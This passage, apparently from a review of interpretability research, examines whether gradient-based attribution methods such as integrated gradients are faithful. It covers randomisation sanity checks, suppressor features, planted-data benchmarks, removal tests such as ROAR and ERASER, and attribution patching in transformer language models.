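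For IG and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs, the original and randomised maps remained similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised the weights in several blocks of layers. The rank correlation between the maps fell to zero almost at once when they kept the signs. Both methods multiply by the input, which doesn't change with the weights, so the shape of a digit on a black background appears whether the weights are learned or random. A heatmap that displays only the size of the scores can therefore look convincing even if the network has learned nothing.

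#### Does the choice of images decide the result?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the original tasks make failure likely. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map highlights the digit, and a random network that responds to edges may produce much the same map. The similarity could then come from the images rather than a fault in the method.

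To separate the two explanations, they designed tasks for which a correct map should look different from a random network's map. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. Guided backpropagation now gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks, and in the second task it highlighted the object that each network needed.

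This disproves the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. It doesn't show that the method is as informative as the gradient, because on the original tasks guided backpropagation still gave nearly identical maps, while the plain gradient's maps changed. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that when the tasks are chosen carefully, the check may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

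#### Noise scores well

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from two tests that ranked attribution methods differently. Guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient, gradient times input and IG when they randomised the network's weights. But it did substantially better than all three when they blurred the highest-scoring patches of ImageNet photographs and measured how far the network's output fell.

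They trace part of the conflict to how the randomisation check measures similarity. The usual measure is close to zero for two unrelated maps, so a method that returned new random noise each time would score very well. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage unrelated to their accuracy.

Randomising the top layers also leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, the layers above can't respond to it either, whatever their weights. In a ResNet, skip connections carry activations around the randomised layer, and the class scores before and after randomisation remain strongly correlated. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as every activation in another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance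 of contributing more to a positive response under random weights. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its structure, and a method whose map loses all of it may be adding noise.

Binder and colleagues recommend using the check to detect whether randomisation changes the maps at all, not to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, because insensitivity to the weights is a good reason to reject a method for debugging, but a larger change in the map doesn't indicate greater accuracy.

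Later tests mostly agree about which methods respond to the weights. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that leaves the backward pass unmodified was sensitive to randomisation on images, and so was DeepLIFT. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) repeats the check on a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and lets them exchange information. IG changed the most of the methods tested, with a cosine similarity of 0.628 between the maps before and after full randomisation. The result for the network's own built-in explanation depended on the similarity measure, a difficulty already seen in tests on other networks. Its cosine similarity was 0.963, which suggests that it failed, but the top tenth of its patches overlapped by only 0.109 between the two maps, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

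### Features that only remove noise

In BlockMNIST, the planted answer is the set of inputs that carry information about the label. A model can use a different set of inputs. In the earlier suppressor example, the model is x₁ − x₂, where x₁ is signal plus noise and x₂ is the noise alone. If the signal is 2 and the noise is 3, the inputs are 5 and 3 and the output is 2.

| Quantity | x₁ = 5 | x₂ = 3 |
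|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 | −1 |
| IG from a zero baseline | 5 | −3 |
| Fall in output when the input is set to zero | 5 | −3 |
| Covariance with the label, for a signal with variance 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first three rows describe the model and correctly show that it uses x₂. Setting x₂ to zero raises the output from 2 to 5. The last row describes the data, in which x₂ alone carries no information about the label.

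*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical version. Suppose a disease raises the level of a marker in the blood, and the marker's normal level differs between men and women, although both get the disease equally often. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so sex can get a large score even though it doesn't affect the risk. The suppressor can even have a larger weight than the informative input. If x₂ records only a tenth of the noise in x₁, the model has to be x₁ − 10x₂, and the gradient for the uninformative input is ten times as large.

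Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically related to the label. That requirement is sensible for finding signs of disease, but not for an auditor checking whether the model uses the patient's sex. A model can use sex even when sex is unrelated to the label, and the gradient would reveal this use while the requirement would exclude it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* adds that changing a suppressor may have no effect on the real outcome, so attributions to it are a poor guide to what to change in the world.

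#### What the benchmarks found

Wilming and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 100 datasets of 8 by 8 pixel images. The signal is in the two left corners and strong noise is in the two upper corners, so the upper right corner contains no information about the class. The gradient, LIME, SHAP and LRP all gave that corner substantial scores. The researchers also measured how well each method separated informative pixels from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over many images, LIME stayed near 0.6 even when classification was almost perfect, while methods based on the covariance between each pixel and the model's output came close to 1. For individual images, the gradient ranked just behind two of these covariance-based methods, so suppressors lowered its score but did not make it useless.

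*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the test to nonlinear problems. Its images contain T-shaped or L-shaped figures on a noisy background. In one problem, the figures can appear anywhere and in any of four orientations. In another, both figures are always present, and the class depends on whether their signs match. Smoothing the noise correlates neighbouring background pixels, which turns some of them into suppressors.

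Smoothed backgrounds usually lowered the scores across the 16 methods tested, including IG, and the three kinds of classifier. In the two problems just described, a simple edge filter that doesn't use the classifier beat nearly every attribution method when the background was smoothed. No method was best overall, and the maps often differed greatly between classifiers with similar accuracy.

These results show whether a map finds the planted figure, but they are harder to read as a measure of faithfulness. The benchmark counts a background pixel as a false positive even if the classifier uses it to cancel noise, so a perfectly faithful map could lose points. The edge filter can win because the benchmark rewards finding shapes. Clark and colleagues also note that a classifier might use only part of a figure, so one of their measures doesn't penalise a map for leaving out the rest.

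#### Removing the credit for suppressors

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) proposes a correction called PatternLocal. Its example has two signals, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance d. The inputs are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the class is the sign of s₁s₂. The function (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) solves the problem by removing the disturbance and multiplying the signals. Its derivative with respect to x₃ is s₁ − s₂. With s₁ = 2, s₂ = 1 and d = 3, the gradient is (1, 2, 1), so the suppressor x₃ gets the same score as x₁.

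PatternLocal first approximates the model near the input by a linear function. It then measures how each feature varies with that function's output across real data points in the neighbourhood. In the example, x₃ does not vary with the output and gets a score of zero. On the images from *XAI-TRIS*, PatternLocal consistently beat the other methods after extensive tuning. It needs representative data near the input, which a user may not have. A score of zero also doesn't mean that the model ignores a feature, since setting x₃ to 0 in the example would change the output from 2 to −10. Someone checking which measurements the model depends on would therefore need x₃ to keep a nonzero score.

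### From planted data to ordinary models

A classifier can use the background of a photograph, so an outline of the object is not necessarily the correct attribution map. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) tries to solve this problem by placing simple shapes on busy scenes that are unrelated to the class, and it treats any attribution to the background as "definitely an error". BlockMNIST and the suppressor examples show that this is too strong. A network can be sensitive to an uninformative region because shapes appear there in other images, or because the region helps it cancel noise.

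The definition of the right answer can also favour particular methods. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) plants five or six informative features among 20 and trains MLPs on the resulting tabular data. For its nonlinear problems, the reference scores are the derivatives of the true function multiplied by the inputs. This tests whether the trained network's derivatives match the true ones. It can't show that gradient times input is the right way to divide the output, because the reference scores are themselves calculated that way.

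Much of the recent evidence on transformers comes from ordinary images. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 methods on eight convolutional networks and vision transformers, using 1,000 photographs with outlined objects. *DAVE* (2026) checks whether attributions for vision transformers, including those from IG and SmoothGrad, fall inside the correct region. Such tests can show that a map highlights the object, but they can't reveal feature leakage, because nobody has established that the rest of the image is irrelevant. It is therefore still unknown whether ordinary vision transformers show the leakage seen in the BlockMNIST networks.

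Subject-verb agreement provides a more natural kind of planted answer. In "the dogs near the house bark", the verb must agree with "dogs", not "house". *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) provides a dataset of such sentences with the correct words marked. The marked words are the ones a competent speaker would use, but a language model might find the right verb form from some other cue. The dataset therefore needs a check that changing the subject changes the model's choice of verb.

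BlockMNIST is informative about its networks because Shah and colleagues made that check. They removed the null block and found that the classifications stayed the same. After such a check, planted data can disprove a general claim, such as that large gradients always mark the inputs that decided the class. They can also isolate a cause, as fixing the digit's position did. We cannot use them to estimate how often the same failure occurs in models trained on ordinary data, because the designer chose the conditions that produce it.

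One experiment with natural images suggests that leakage is not inevitable. Yona and Greenfeld paired photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and placed them in random positions. Only the photograph from the first group determined the label. After they fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs to about 77% accuracy, its plain gradients highlighted the relevant photograph and not the other one. They show this only for selected examples, which is weaker evidence than a measurement over the whole dataset. But the position varied here as it did in BlockMNIST, so varying the position may not be enough to cause leakage on its own.

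## Tests that remove the highlighted inputs

Most trained models have no planted answer to check attributions against. Instead, researchers usually remove the parts of the input with the highest scores, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. This measures the effect of replacing all those features together, and the result depends on what replaces them.

### Deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

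For images, the usual tests add or remove pixels in order of their scores, as Zhuo and Ge did for IG². A *deletion* test blacks out pixels in steps, starting with the highest-scoring. An *insertion* test starts from a black image and restores pixels in the same order. The result of either test is the network's average probability for its original class over the steps.

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, ran both tests on 3,000 ImageNet photographs. These are some of their results for a ResNet-50:

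| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.154 | 0.065 |
| Input gradient | 0.257 | 0.125 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.395 | 0.117 |
| GradCAM | 0.563 | 0.139 |

IG has the best deletion score and the worst insertion score, probably because its highest scores fall on scattered single pixels. Blacking out those pixels disturbs the whole picture, but those pixels alone on a black background show nothing recognisable.

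For text, the usual measures come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of datasets in which people marked the words that support each answer. If p is the probability of the model's original answer, the two measures are

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(highlighted words alone)

High comprehensiveness means the model's confidence depended on the highlighted words. Low sufficiency is the good result, despite the name, because it means those words alone are enough to maintain that confidence.

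*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) uses the example "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model rates as positive with probability 0.78. If "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone give 0.72, the sufficiency is 0.06, so the two words are nearly enough for the prediction. Suppose that deleting them leaves the probability at 0.70, because "witty" is still there. The comprehensiveness is then only 0.08, so the prediction barely depends on them.

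### Did the score fall because the input was strange?

A photograph with a third of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data, and so is a film review cut down to four words. When the model's confidence falls on such an input, the cause may be the loss of evidence or the oddness of the input.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large the second effect can be. The researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs classified 76.68% of those correctly, but only 0.5% of the altered images. A new ResNet-50 trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, and most of the original network's drop in accuracy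 occurred because they were unlike its training data.

Their benchmark, *remove and retrain* (ROAR), therefore trains a new network after every removal:

1. Compute the attributions for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and average the result over five such networks.

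The better the ranking, the faster accuracy should fall. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 rankings on ImageNet and two other photograph datasets. The input gradient, guided backpropagation and IG did no better than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient map, although it takes 15 times the computation. Two SmoothGrad variants did much better than random. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

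*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found a similar result on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. New networks kept their full accuracy until 70% of the pixels had been removed in the order of IG's ranking.

### What retraining confuses

ROAR has the same weakness as DiffROAR, because the new network may use pixels that the original ignored. If these duplicate the highlighted pixels, accuracy will not fall, even if the map is faithful. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is partly why they test several levels of removal. Accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy is gone. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of a dataset more than how well it explains a particular model.

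Hooker and colleagues defend retraining with an artificial example. They generate 16 features, of which only the first four carry information about the label, and remove the 12 uninformative ones first, which they call the worst possible order. A least-squares model loses accuracy quickly if it isn't retrained, but a retrained one stays accurate until the informative features are removed. They conclude that the test without retraining can give a good score to a completely wrong ranking.

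But all 16 features contain the same noise term in different amounts, and the least-squares model uses the 12 as suppressors to cancel that noise, so it does depend on them. Its loss of accuracy correctly measures that dependence, while retraining correctly identifies which features carry information about the label. Similarly, when IG does no better than random pixels under ROAR, this shows that a new network can use other pixels in place of those IG highlights, not that the original network ignored them.

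*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels in the altered images. If a method blanks out exactly the strokes of a handwritten 7, the blank area still has the shape of a 7.

#### A bias towards blurry maps

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR also gives better scores when the removed pixels form certain shapes. They compared removing scattered pixels from photographs of birds with removing a single rectangle. In both cases they chose the pixels at random, without using any model.

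| Share of the image removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A network can fill in a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not when the neighbours are gone too. Any method with smooth maps, which give neighbouring pixels similar scores, therefore has an advantage. Song and colleagues confirmed this by blurring attribution maps before running ROAR. The blur uses neither the model nor the image, so it can't add information about what the model does. Yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, though some gains were small. Blurring also helped in 78 of 81 comparisons in ROAD, a variant of ROAR designed to remove such distortions.

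They also give a small proof that a map can score better after losing all its information about the model. In it, the first of two coin tosses determines the label, and the second is irrelevant. One map marks whichever coin the model is said to rely on. Half the time this is the irrelevant coin, so removing the marked coin leaves the label readable. Another map always marks the first coin, so removing that coin always removes the label. This map gets a better ROAR score, even though it is the same for every model.

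This weakens comparisons between GradCAM, whose maps are smooth, and IG. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* suggests smoothness as the reason GradCAM scored slightly higher than the paper's own method, and smoothing that method's maps removed the difference. Random pixels are a reasonable control for a speckled map, but a smooth map should have to outperform random smooth patches.

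### Training the model to expect missing words

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reject part of the usual objection to testing models on unfamiliar inputs. They argue that if a single trained model's confidence falls when features are replaced, the replacement clearly caused the fall. Asking what the model would have done if such inputs had been familiar is, in their view, asking about a different model.

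Hase and colleagues object that removing inputs can produce explanations that don't reflect what the model learned from data about the features, which is what people expect an explanation to show. Suppose someone trains a classifier on single words and explains each prediction by replacing the word with a special mask token. The classifier never saw that token in training, so its output for the token depends on the random starting weights and the training settings. Every explanation then compares the real prediction with an arbitrary number. Hase and colleagues call such explanations *socially misaligned*, Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey something other than what people expect.

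How much this matters depends on what replaces the removed inputs. Hase and colleagues removed random words from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa, two language models they had trained to classify text, and compared five ways of doing so. Accuracy fell least when they used the mask token or blocked the model's attention to the missing words. Setting the word embeddings to zero, the baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for text, lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more on a sentiment task.

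Their remedy is *Counterfactual Training*. For every training example, they add a copy with the same label in which only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words remain. This lowered test accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and it improved accuracy on inputs with missing words by up to 22.9 points. It also changed the test scores. The table shows results for SNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, in percentage points of confidence:

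| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, retrained | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |

*Random search* tries many random sets of words and keeps the one that does best on the test itself. It beat IG on both measures in all five datasets of the main comparison, so there were better sets that IG did not find. This doesn't mean that IG was worse than a random ranking, because random search, unlike IG, optimises the test score directly.

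Random search found fragments that made the ordinary model slightly more confident than the full text did, so the sufficiency score was negative. After Counterfactual Training, the best fragments the search found left the model 15 points less confident than the full text did. Hase and colleagues explain that it is easier to push a model's confidence to 0 or 1 with kinds of input it wasn't trained on. Some of the excellent scores for ordinary models therefore reflect their odd behaviour on fragments.

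Unlike ROAR, this approach can test a single explanation of a single prediction on the model that made the prediction. But, as with adversarial training, the result applies only to models given the special training. Hase and colleagues concede that the random starting weights may still have some influence.

#### Building the test into pretraining

The company Guide Labs extends this idea to training a language model from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. *Agreement* requires the scores to predict, within some tolerance, the effects of a stated set of interventions. *Validity* requires that the model has trained on the altered inputs those interventions produce. By these standards, gradient methods lack agreement, and occlusion with an arbitrary filler lacks validity.

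Their model, Steerling-8B, is a *diffusion* language model. It is trained to restore text in which a random share of the tokens, from none to all, has been masked, so masks are a normal part of its input. A token's score is the drop in the output's logit when a mask replaces that token. This measures the effect of the replacement without using a gradient. The model performed within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

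Masking can give ambiguous results even when the model was trained with masks. Such a model learns to treat a mask as an unknown word and to predict as well as it can from the rest. If the context makes the hidden word obvious, masking it may barely change the output, even when the model uses the word whenever it is visible. The *conditioning* rule for Shapley values has a similar effect. Scores for single tokens also don't show what happens when several are masked together.

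### Results for language models

Ordinary language models have had no such training, so testers need controls for the damage that removal does. Basu and Chakraborty use random sets of words as the control. They keep the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and calculate how much of the prediction survives:

retention = [p(kept words) − p(empty text)] / [p(full text) − p(empty text)]

In the film example, the empty text gives 0.50, so "gorgeous" and "seductive" retain (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79%. The test then repeats this calculation for 50 random sets of words of the same size. The *win rate* is the share of random sets that retain less than the highlighted words do, so chance would give 50%.

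Basu and Chakraborty tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets. When they deleted all but the highlighted words, win rates for gradient attributions ranged from 29.5% for GPT-2 to 97.2% for Llama 3.1, both on a version of SNLI. Half of the 28 gradient results were below 50%, compared with 4 of the 28 for attention weights, which show how strongly the model draws on each token. Their term for any result below 50%, "anti-faithful", is too strong for most of the 14 gradient results, since only two were below 40%. The gradient scores were often highest for function words at the start of the sentence. In the film example, the top words were "a" and "movie", which did worse than every random set.

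Basu and Chakraborty also tried filling the gaps with text from other examples instead of closing them up. For Llama 3.2 on the SNLI task, this cut the win rate of attention from 86.4% to 42.6%, while the gradient's win rate hardly moved, from 83.7% to 83.4%. Such large gaps were unusual, and the median difference for attention on short texts was 1.7 points. But someone who had used only one kind of removal could not have known whether the choice made a large difference. Comparing highlighted fragments with random ones corrects for their strangeness only if both are equally strange, and a string of adjectives may well be odder than a random sample of words.

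ICE left IG out of its tests of large models because IG needed too much memory. Huang and Chan (2026) include it in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. They start from an existing "soft" test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score (between 0 and 1), sets the embeddings of the other words to zero, and measures how far the model's distribution over next words moves.

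This test favours methods with high average scores, because it keeps more words when scores are higher. On film reviews with a Llama model, it kept an average of 80 words with random scores and 18 with integrated gradients (IG). Random scores also did better than IG, 0.132 against 0.089, in the version of the test that keeps the important words.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score to the same power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target. For example, scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 keep half of the words on average. Squaring them gives 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, which keep 30%. The order of the scores stays the same, and every method keeps the same expected number of words. They repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and take the area under the curve.

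With this control, IG did better than random scores in the test that keeps the important words, averaging 0.504 to 0.427 on one model and 0.458 to 0.365 on the other across five datasets. The plain gradient did about as well as IG. Results were weaker in the test that removes the important words, where IG led by 0.864 to 0.779 on one model but tied with random scores at 0.499 on the other. On short film-review sentences, removing words at random changed both models' outputs more than removing them according to IG, the gradient, gradient times input or DeepLIFT.

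Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or the methods rank the wrong words highest. They computed IG with only 16 steps, fewer than its inventors recommend, so a more exact calculation might do better.

IG may be more reliable for larger pieces of a prompt. In *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*, Datta, Wang and colleagues use IG to score the worked examples in prompts that teach a task through a few of them. They report that the scores reliably capture each example's influence on the prediction. Later examples generally score higher, a bias that researchers had also found with gradient-free methods. Whole examples are convenient to remove because a prompt with three examples instead of four is still an ordinary prompt.

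### Tests that rank the same explanations differently

Better controls would not make all these tests agree, because the tests measure different things. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, using a model with four features that are either on or off. The output is 20 when all four are on, and switching off feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. The paper compares three sets of scores on three criteria. The first criterion, *infidelity*, is the average squared error of the scores as predictions of these four effects. The other two are sufficiency and comprehensiveness for the two highest-scoring features.

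| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is best on one criterion. The scores in the first row exactly match the four replacement effects, yet that row comes last on both of the other criteria. This happens because the features interact. Features 1 and 2 have the largest effects when everything else is on, but with only those two on, the output is just 1, whereas with only features 3 and 4 on, it is 6. The criteria disagree even though switching a feature on never lowers this model's output. The disagreement doesn't depend on unusual inputs, and more data wouldn't resolve it.

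The same thing happens with real networks. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation on BERT. AttnLRP, which also sends relevance back through the attention weights, did better on insertion and deletion, the more common benchmarks. CP-LRP, which treats those weights as fixed, correlated better with the effect of removing one word at a time, so it is the better choice for estimating that effect.

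Shanklin and colleagues analyse eight criteria for faithfulness. Some test whether scores predict changes in the output, some whether the output falls when the highlighted features are removed, and others whether those features alone are enough to preserve it. They argue that requiring faithfulness in general doesn't determine which criterion to use, and that the choice must depend on the purpose of the explanation.

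One test case is the notice that a US lender must send to a rejected applicant, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among the factors, then naming the factors with the largest shares. The official guidance accepts more than one method, such as comparing the applicant with people who only just passed or with all applicants. The legal text therefore leaves the baseline and the rule for sharing credit partly open. If the notice is supposed to help the applicant succeed next time, a natural test would be to improve the named factors and see whether the decision changes. Large Shapley shares don't guarantee that it will.

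### Equal scores for different explanations

Two attributions can also do equally well on a removal test and still give different accounts of the model. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) studied neural networks that plan delivery routes one customer at a time. Afifi altered the customer with the highest attribution and checked whether the network's choice changed. With the gradient, it changed in 46–52% of steps, depending on the network. Averaged over six networks, the scores for the gradient, IG and DeepLIFT were within 0.02 of each other.

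A dispatcher would more likely ask which *kind* of information drove the choice, and the methods disagreed about that. For the networks with a standard attention-based encoder, the gradient gave about 60% of the total attribution to vehicle capacity and customer demand. IG gave the largest share, over 40%, to delivery time windows. DeepLIFT put more weight on the state of the route so far.

Afifi concludes that the three methods are equally faithful but highlight different things. The test supports a narrower claim, because it ranks customers by the sum of the absolute values of all their feature scores, then alters a customer as a whole. Two methods can therefore pick the same customer for opposite reasons and get the same result. Finding out whether capacity or time windows mattered more would require changing each separately.

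Part of the score was also unrelated to training. With random weights, the attention-based networks still changed their choice in 27% of steps, compared with 47% after training. The networks with graph-based encoders did so in 12–14% of steps with random weights, compared with 47–49% after training.

### The same output by another internal route

Insertion tests rely on the assumption that restored pixels which bring back the original prediction do so for the original reasons. Zhang and McMillan show that this can be false. Their method searches directly for the pixel ranking with the highest insertion score. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, it scored 0.849, compared with 0.563 for GradCAM, but its maps were fragmented and noisy.

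They then looked inside the network. For each photograph, they switched off channels in the last feature block one by one, always choosing the one that hurt the prediction most, until the probability of the class had halved. With these channels still off, they repeated the insertion test and calculated

ρ = insertion score with the channels off / insertion score with the channels on

For GradCAM and other established methods, ρ was between 0.38 and 0.46, so more than half of the score depended on the channels that had supported the original prediction. For the optimised ranking, ρ was 0.82, so its partial images were producing the right class mostly through other channels. Switching off the same number of random channels made almost no difference for any method.

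In another check, they ran the method on an all-black image with a particular class as the target. On six networks, it succeeded for 93–100% of the classes. The image contained nothing to reveal, so the patterns that produced the class came from the masking.

The researchers largely prevented this by blocking any step of the search that moved the network's internal activations further from their values on the original photograph. ρ then fell to 0.42 and the insertion score to 0.590, so nearly all of the method's lead over GradCAM had come from such steps.

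Ordinary gradient methods don't search for a high insertion score, so they have less opportunity to exploit the test this way. The result is therefore a stronger warning about methods tuned on the same benchmark used to evaluate them. The earlier difficulty also recurs inside the network, because setting a channel to zero can create an internal state that no real photograph produces. Zhang and McMillan acknowledge this and had not tried replacing the channel's activations with those from another real image.

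## Gradient estimates checked against interventions inside language models

*Activation patching* replaces an internal activation with the value it takes on another input, rather than switching it off, and measures how the output changes. Researchers use it to find which components of a language model produce a particular behaviour. In one standard prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". The researcher runs the model on this prompt and on a copy with the names changed, then reruns the original prompt with one component's activation taken from the run on the copy. If the log-probability of "Mary" falls by 2, the component's replacement effect for this pair of prompts is −2.

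These language models are *transformers*. They keep a running vector, called the *residual stream*, for each token, and every layer adds to it. A layer's *attention heads* carry information from one token to another, while its MLP processes each token separately. Each component tested requires another run of the model. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B for a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

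*Attribution patching*, which the researcher Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. Let a be a component's activation on the original prompt, a + δ its activation on the other prompt, and M the output score as a function of that activation. Then

true effect: Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimate: Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

The estimate is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion. Unlike IG, it uses the gradient at only one endpoint. It estimates the effect of a replacement, so anyone can check it by making the replacement and running the model.

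If M(a) = a² and patching moves a from 1 to 2, the true effect is 4 − 1 = 3. The slope at 1 is 2, so the gradient estimate is 2 × 1 = 2. The second derivative is also 2, so the second-order term, ½ × 2 × 1² = 1, accounts for the difference. Patching from 2 to 1 gives an estimate of −4, but the true effect is −3. At a = 0 the slope is zero, so the estimate is zero for every replacement, even though moving a to 1 changes the output by 1.

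### Early checks

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to *edges*, the signals that one component passes to a later one. They compared it with activation patching in a four-layer model that completes Python docstrings. The agreement was weak (R² = 0.27), and the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, so the true effects were typically about half as large as the estimates. For the worst outliers, they moved the activation gradually from one value to the other and found that the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the slope at the start gave too large an estimate.

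The estimates were still useful for finding a *circuit*, a small set of components and edges that carries out a task. Syed and colleagues kept the edges with the largest estimates and compared them with circuits that researchers had worked out by hand for three tasks. Averaged over the tasks, this method recovered the known circuits better than ACDC, an automated search that uses actual activation patching instead of gradient estimates. The method can work even if the estimates are the wrong size, because the important edges only need to score higher than the rest. The hand-made circuits are also imperfect, which limits what we can conclude from agreement with them.

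The method is useless when the output score is KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. KL divergence is zero before any patch and can't be negative, so its gradient at that point is zero, and so is every estimate. Syed and colleagues avoided KL divergence for this reason.

Kramár and colleagues looked for false negatives, components with large effects but small estimates, and found two causes, one of which is saturation in attention. A head compares a *query* from the current token with a *key* from each token it can draw on, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into weights. If only one key changes, its weight is a logistic function of its score relative to the others. At a relative score of 6, the weight is 0.9975 and the slope is about 0.0025. If patching lowers the score to −2, the weight falls by 0.88, but extrapolating from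 the slope gives a fall of only 0.02. They fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for what follows, which takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.00 through one path and lowers it by 0.90 through another, so its true effect is 0.10. If the gradient estimates the second path's effect as −0.99, an error of 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. A technique called GradDrop repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking that layer's contribution each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. This helps because effects that nearly cancel in one repetition are unlikely to do so in all of them.

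Attribution patching with both repairs is called AtP\*. In tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, unrepaired attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than the other fast methods, and the repairs further reduced false negatives. GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt. They tested how well the estimates ranked the components, but not how close they were to the true effect sizes. To remove false positives, they recommend checking every component near the top of the ranking with activation patching. Patching random groups of the remaining components then gives a statistical upper limit on any effect that the ranking missed.

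Attributions to neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites an activation vector as the sum of a few *features* from a large learned set, plus an error term. Many of these features are easier to interpret than neurons, such as one that is active on plural nouns. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used pairs of prompts like "The teacher" and "The teachers" to estimate how such features in Pythia-70M affect the model's preference between "is" and "are". Attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first layer's MLP and the early residual stream. Averaging the gradient over ten points, as IG does, improved these estimates considerably, so they used this method for the rest of the work.

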